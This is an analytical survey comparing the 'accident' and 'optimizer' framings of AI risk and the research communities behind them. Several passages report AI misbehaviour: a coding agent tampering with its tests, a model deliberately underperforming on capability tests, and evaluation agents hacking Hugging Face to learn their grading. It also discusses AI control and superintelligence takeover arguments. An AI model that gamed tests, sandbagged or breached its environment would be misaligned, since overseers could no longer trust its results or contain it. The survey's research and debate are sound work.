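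Epistemic drift is a weaker part of the argument. A model that is consistently wrong has high bias, which the researchers' method is designed to detect if someone supplies up-to-date correct answers. Kinne's example lacks those answers, and a different statistic would not provide them. She gives no measured case of drift in an AI model. Her evidence is a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 43 percent of recalls came within a year of authorization. Recalled devices disproportionately lacked clinical trials, which suggests too little testing before release at least as much as a slow decline afterwards. Kinne also founded a company with a method for detecting drift, so she has a commercial interest in the problem.

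If drift is common, the remedy is to keep checking systems against real outcomes after release, which is ordinary accident prevention. Kinne's objection therefore weakens the case for using this research to choose between the framings, but not the case for preventing accidents. The legal definitions share the weakness she finds in one-off validation. A slow decline in the quality of a medical system's advice would not qualify as a serious incident under European law until it had harmed someone, and it would probably never qualify as a critical safety incident under California law.

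### What large companies acknowledge

Laws like these depend on companies to recognize their own risks. To look for signs that they do, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched 539 public company documents for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. The documents came from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. An AI model sorted the passages, and people checked the results.

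Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Eighteen acknowledged that AI systems might lack capability or robustness, which is close to the accident framing. Only two acknowledged misalignment, even though the study's definition includes reward hacking as well as power-seeking. Discrimination was the most commonly acknowledged risk, at 41 companies. None mentioned competitive pressure to release unsafe systems.

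Much of this difference may be reasonable. A supermarket that buys a chatbot can see it give wrong answers and may have to compensate customers, but it has little influence over how the developer trained the model. The 13 companies in the group that develop general-purpose AI do not have that excuse. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment.

The study measured what companies publish, which may not reflect how well they manage risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some action on AI risks, but rarely in enough detail for Saeri and colleagues to match it to a particular risk. They also studied only listed companies, which excludes several developers of the most capable models. Those developers publish long documents about misalignment, so the figures are a poor guide to them.

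Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks, with additions for their industry and role. They point out that when the United Kingdom made listed companies report greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to European peers. But emissions are much easier to measure than misalignment, and a company could meet a reporting rule on misalignment by repeating the same legal boilerplate each year.

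California requires the largest AI developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. From January, New York will be able to fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to comply with its framework and up to $3 million for later ones. These laws give the public a way to hold companies to their promises, but they could also encourage companies to promise less.

### A limit on competence

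The laws in California and New York use a computing threshold to decide which developers have duties, but they do not limit how capable a model may become. A stricter rule could forbid developers to build a model above a set level of capability until they show that their safeguards are adequate.

A rule like this would treat competence itself as the hazard, so it could apply even if nobody had been injured, caught the model lying or learned its goals. This follows fairly directly from the optimizer framing, in which a flaw in an objective may do little harm until a system is capable enough to exploit it. The rule also avoids relying only on how well a model behaves in tests to warn of danger.

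Such a limit needs a measure of ability. One candidate is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each word, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, then over *N* words

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

If the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Better prediction means lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would presumably be a minimum perplexity.

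The optimizer framing implies, however, that a perplexity limit would itself be a misspecified objective for companies. They would still want capable models, and they could stay within the limit while improving abilities it does not measure. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to work for a week without help may be far more dangerous than we would expect from how well it predicts text.

The threshold in the California and New York laws avoids part of this problem because it counts the computing used for reinforcement learning as well as for the original training. But it cannot account for methods that produce a more capable model from the same computing. A broad set of tests would be harder to get around by shifting effort elsewhere, although a model that recognized the tests might deliberately do badly on them.

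Even with a perfect measure of ability, someone would have to decide which safeguards are adequate, which requires judging how a model more capable than people will behave. A limit based on ability would also not prevent harm from weaker systems, such as the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

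## Which research communities use each framing

Four research communities do most of the work on AI risk. Each leans towards one framing, but none uses it exclusively. People who investigate self-driving car crashes like the one that killed Elaine Herzberg have usually trained, published and found funding in different places from people who want a legal limit on AI capabilities.

### Four communities

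The accident framing comes from safety engineers, the oldest group. Most train as engineers, though they have learned a great deal from social scientists such as Perrow and Reason. They work for manufacturers, transport companies and government agencies. They trust accident investigations, reports of near misses and analyses of how a particular system could go wrong, so one well-investigated crash can change a design.

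Machine-learning researchers who work on robustness want systems to keep working when conditions change. They mostly study systems that fail through incompetence, which fits the accident framing. They train in computer science and statistics, publish at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and get most of their funding from technology companies and public research agencies. Their usual evidence is a benchmark score, such as how much accuracy an image classifier loses on noisy pictures.

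Machine-learning researchers in general have long supported safety work without having to choose a framing. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed them and found that 68 percent wanted the field to prioritize AI safety more, compared with 47 percent in a similar survey from 2016. The 2021 survey defined AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, so researchers worried about errors on noisy images or about an AI takeover could all agree.

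AI ethics scholars include computer scientists, lawyers, sociologists and philosophers. Their two largest conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both began in 2018. They often audit systems that are already in use, and they treat the experiences of the people affected as evidence. Many work at universities and companies, and charitable foundations fund some of the research. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, for example, helped Timnit Gebru start the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, after she left Google.

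The alignment community grew up largely outside computer science departments. MIRI began in 2000 under another name, and Yudkowsky started the discussion site LessWrong in 2009. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, which ran at Oxford from 2005 to 2024. Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, later brought in recruits and donors. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. AI companies have since hired many alignment researchers.

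The community's early members relied on philosophical argument, thought experiments and mathematics, as in MIRI's technical agenda. Experiments on language models now matter much more. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that there is still no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety. New work often appears first as a preprint or a blog post.

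This community commonly uses the optimizer framing, but its members disagree about how a catastrophe would start. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) asked colleagues whether most of the danger comes from systems that consistently have large unintended goals or from systems that only very rarely do. RohanS was about 90 percent confident that current models do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs and, if so, 80 percent confident that this would still be true of early superintelligences. RohanS thought the rare exceptions could still create a more than 10 percent risk to humanity's survival. Owen Cotton-Barratt tentatively disagreed and attributed most of the risk to systems with consistent bad goals.

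Whether a danger comes from rare lapses doesn't cleanly separate the two framings. Such a danger sounds more like the accident framing than the paperclip machine does, but a single lapse by a very capable system could still be competent pursuit of a bad goal.

### Ethics and safety are not the two framings

Researchers in both AI ethics and AI safety study the failures described by the accident framing and the optimizer framing, although ethics scholars tend to study present harms and alignment researchers tend to study future ones.

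| | The system fails at its task | The system succeeds at a harmful or incomplete task |
|---|---|---|
| **AI ethics** | Face-analysis software makes far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. | Police use accurate face recognition to track peaceful protesters. |
| **AI safety** | An image classifier makes mistakes when the picture is noisy. | A coding agent tampers with its tests to get a high score. |

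Neither framing fits the protesters' case well. The software has not malfunctioned, and its owner is getting what it wants. The optimizer framing is about whether a system's goal matches what "people" want, which helps little when the police and the protesters want different things. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes this as a basic difference between the fields, with ethics scholars asking whose values and interests an objective represents and safety researchers asking how to make a system keep to it.

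The healthcare model that used cost to estimate illness had the same kind of fault as the grid agent with the bad reward. But the healthcare model is a standard example of racial bias, so most people would class it as an ethics problem, and sorting research by field would separate the two failures.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between AI ethics and AI safety research. They began with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, ethics and security. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard papers whose main topic was neither. The second step was necessary because, in a test on hand-labelled papers, searching for the ethics terms alone had included 56 percent of the papers it should have excluded. The final collection had 6,442 papers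 by 20,690 authors.

Each paper received a score:

score = safety terms found / all terms found

A paper that matches three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. Papers that score 1 count as pure safety, those that score 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. Only 9.5 percent of papers were mixed, and the others were split almost equally between the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller then looked at the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. If authors had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been roughly half. Collaborations between the camps also depended on a small number of people. According to the abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of bridging connections, but the results table gives the figure for authors. It shows that the best-connected 5 percent of authors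 were on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two camps.

These results are weaker than they look. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the best-connected 5 percent of authors were still on 86.4 percent of the chains. Almost all of the concentration therefore comes from a few very prolific authors, a pattern common in science, rather than from any gap between safety and ethics.

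The 83.1 percent figure has a different problem, which is that some of the separation comes from the method. By the paper's own count, 51 percent of these authors were mixed. Co-authors share their paper's score, so someone with only pure safety papers can't have written one with someone who has only pure ethics papers. The data can therefore include collaborations between the camps only if Roytburg and Miller assigned mixed authors to one side or the other, and the percentages they report are consistent with everyone belonging to one of two camps. The shared score also makes co-authors more likely to get the same label.

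A third result is partly reassuring, because ethics scholars were on average slightly further from each other in the network than from safety researchers. Only 16.9 percent of pairs with one author from each camp were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random, but the figure for pairs of ethics authors was even lower, at 15.0 percent.

The study probably shows that the two fields collaborate less than they could. It can't show anything about the two framings, because its list of safety terms includes "reward hacking" and "power-seeking" as well as "distributional shift", "testing" and "validation". A paper on the grid agent with the bad reward and a paper on the agent without the maintenance record could both score 1. A paper on the healthcare model would probably score 0 because it would use terms such as "racial bias".

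Some important collaborations also happen outside conferences. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists among its authors Stuart Russell, who warned about machines with fixed objectives, and Deborah Raji, who criticized safety researchers for overlooking organizations. It also lists Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who reject the idea of AI as an impending superintelligence, and John McDermid, a safety engineer. Roytburg and Miller fault the report for largely neglecting bias and fairness, so a shared author list doesn't guarantee equal space for every group's concerns.

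### What each field publishes

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorts them into eight types of risk. The largest group is about systems that work badly when their data contain noise or outliers. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contains mathematical work on agents that resist correction or bypass their rewards, and papers on superintelligence and human extinction.

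"AI Safety for Everyone" concludes that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering. It argues that presenting the field mainly as a response to existential risk could exclude researchers with other motives and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. It still supports continued research on existential risk.

The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed safety research leaned heavily towards the accident framing, at least until the search ended in November 2023. It is a poor guide to how many people held the optimizer framing, because its search terms included words beginning with "robust", which were bound to find a lot of work on robustness, and it left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the alignment community writes. The review also put some research on misaligned goals into a larger category, "lack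 of control enforcement".

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 paper corrects some of this. They added 1,397 papers from 35 organizations, including MIRI and Anthropic, and from individual researchers, then compared the enlarged safety collection with 1,770 papers from FAccT and AIES. The most common risk in the safety papers was now "system misspecification", so the earlier ranking had depended on which sources they used. This category covers wrong objectives but also poor modelling choices and unreliable benchmarks. Work on robustness was still the most common kind of remedy.

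Ethics and safety researchers differ partly in method. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, but safety researchers almost never do. Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, but ethics researchers want explanations in order to hold someone accountable for a failure, while safety researchers hope to use them to prevent it. Both fields also worry about misleading benchmarks, weak governance and how systems behave on unfamiliar data.

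The language of the two collections has grown more similar over the years, mostly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. One of them, working alone, classified every paper from its title and abstract, so the finer comparisons are somewhat uncertain.

Both reviews probably undercount safety engineers because they excluded papers about a single application. The 2026 paper gives safe AI for electrical grids as an example of an excluded topic.

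### Four ways of handling the quarrel

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe four ways ethics and safety researchers deal with each other. In *radical confrontation*, each side tries to discredit the other. In *disengagement*, people avoid the disagreement and call for a focus on technical work. In *compartmentalized coexistence*, the two groups politely divide the work, with one taking fairness and the other alignment, perhaps at the same conference but in separate sessions. In *critical bridging*, they state their disagreements openly while working together on shared problems, for example by jointly attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

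They favour critical bridging and think shared problems are an easier place to start than shared values, though they admit that compromise can sometimes weaken a justified criticism. Coexistence has a drawback that matters for accidents too, since both groups may neglect a problem they share. This could easily happen with the healthcare model if ethics researchers measured the bias and left objectives to the alignment researchers.

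Confrontation between the AI ethics and AI safety communities gets the most attention. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes the AI critic Meredith Whittaker dismissing existential risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Ethics scholars' main complaint is that talk of existential risk diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Häggström, who sympathizes with the safety side, found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side.

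Häggström also cites two early studies that count against the complaint. In one, attention and resources for AI ethics appeared to rise during 2023, after a surge of publicity about existential risk. In the other, an experiment, people were more supportive of work on ethics problems if they had first read about AI safety concerns. Häggström says neither study is conclusive. Other AI developments in 2023 may have contributed to the rise found in the first.

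Critics still make this complaint. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that September, and that both panic about rogue minds and utopian hype rest on broken metaphors. But not all critics of superintelligence talk want to call AI ordinary. Watters (2026) also rejects that label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

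### Two public statements from 2025

The label comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually, through people's decisions about how to use them. The essay relies on the kind of remedies that safety engineers recommend. Five months later Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the best-known recent statement of the optimizer framing. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

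In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new model, whether impressive or disappointing, should not change anyone's mind about their view. They expect slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly, because organizations, laws and habits take time to change. Evidence against their view would have to come from how AI is used, such as AI transforming industries without the usual delays.

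They also made two predictions that are easier to check: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply, expects evidence to falsify both.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can test an AI system only while it is too weak to overpower them, and that they might have no chance to recover from the first failure of a system strong enough to do so. Their book compares this to a space probe, which engineers cannot repair after launch. By this reasoning, a model's good behavior would not reassure them, but a mature science of what goes on inside AI systems should, if it were good enough to predict what a much more capable system will do.

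They also expect AI to go from human to superhuman ability with little warning. *The Problem*, a MIRI essay that makes a similar case, cites the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the worst professionals to never losing one to the best. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines quickly surpassed people at chess, but they think few real tasks are like that. In their view, trained forecasters with good tools are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

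A test of forecasting would therefore be informative, but might not change either side's view much. If AI clearly beat the best teams, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give up their claim about forecasting, but could still expect slow effects on the economy. If it didn't, Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the system was not yet capable enough. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar difficulty when they call the two outlooks worldviews, each with its own vocabulary and ways of reading evidence. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

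The more direct disagreement is about control. They argue in their guide that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the writer Scott Alexander, rejects this claim and five others. Evidence about whether people can contain capable agents should matter to both sides, and some has since begun to appear.

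### What changed in 2026

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan clarified that their argument about slow adoption does not apply to misuse, because attackers don't need to wait for organizations to adapt. They recommend resilience, meaning defences spread across society, such as better software patching and screening of synthetic DNA orders. They prefer this to restrictions on AI companies, partly because other developers can match the best models within months.

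The essay is about misuse, but its concession seems to apply to misalignment too. An agent with a bad goal would not have to wait for slow institutions either, once someone had given it access to the systems it needed.

Narayanan has also given more weight to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help. The 2025 guide barely treated this as a point of disagreement, arguing that better technical design cannot remove obstacles in the outside world, though it conceded in a footnote that recursive self-improvement would make its view more likely to be wrong. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause.

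In a later note about Anthropic's figures on automated research, Narayanan said he did not think such a discontinuity was close. He expected people to stay in control because they would still do the parts of research that are hard to specify. But he wrote that the balance "can break" with fully automated self-improvement, and suggested it as a better target for regulation than computing thresholds. This brings him closer to Yudkowsky and Soares on one point, since all three now identify a development after which the past would be a poor guide.

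### Does the community produce the framing?

During an evaluation in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation would grade them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community has largely treated such incidents as a crisis for alignment. They offer their own view as a middle ground between that community's view and that of cybersecurity specialists.

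The facts fit both framings. The agents were trying to get a better grade, which looks like optimization, and they could pursue it because the test environment did not contain them, which looks like a failed safeguard. Researchers may notice the part of the problem they were trained to solve. Their concerns may also have led them to their field, with those who worry about bad goals choosing alignment research and those who worry about weak barriers choosing security.

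Individual careers give some support to both explanations. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI. Häggström recalls that Aaronson had thought until a few months earlier that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing, and then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Aaronson seems to have picked up the division from the people he joined. Narayanan, by contrast, changed his emphasis while staying at Princeton, as AI took on more of the work of research. A writer's intended audience may also matter, since Amodei and colleagues, writing for machine-learning researchers, presented wrong objectives as a source of accidents.

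The large studies can't settle the question, because they sorted papers by field or topic and did not record what each author thought would cause the harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also list the influence of funding as an open question. A better study could track which causes of harm researchers describe in their papers and blog posts before and after they change employers. If the framing usually changed after the move, the new colleagues or funders probably influenced it, but if it usually changed before, the researchers were probably moving to join others who already agreed with them.
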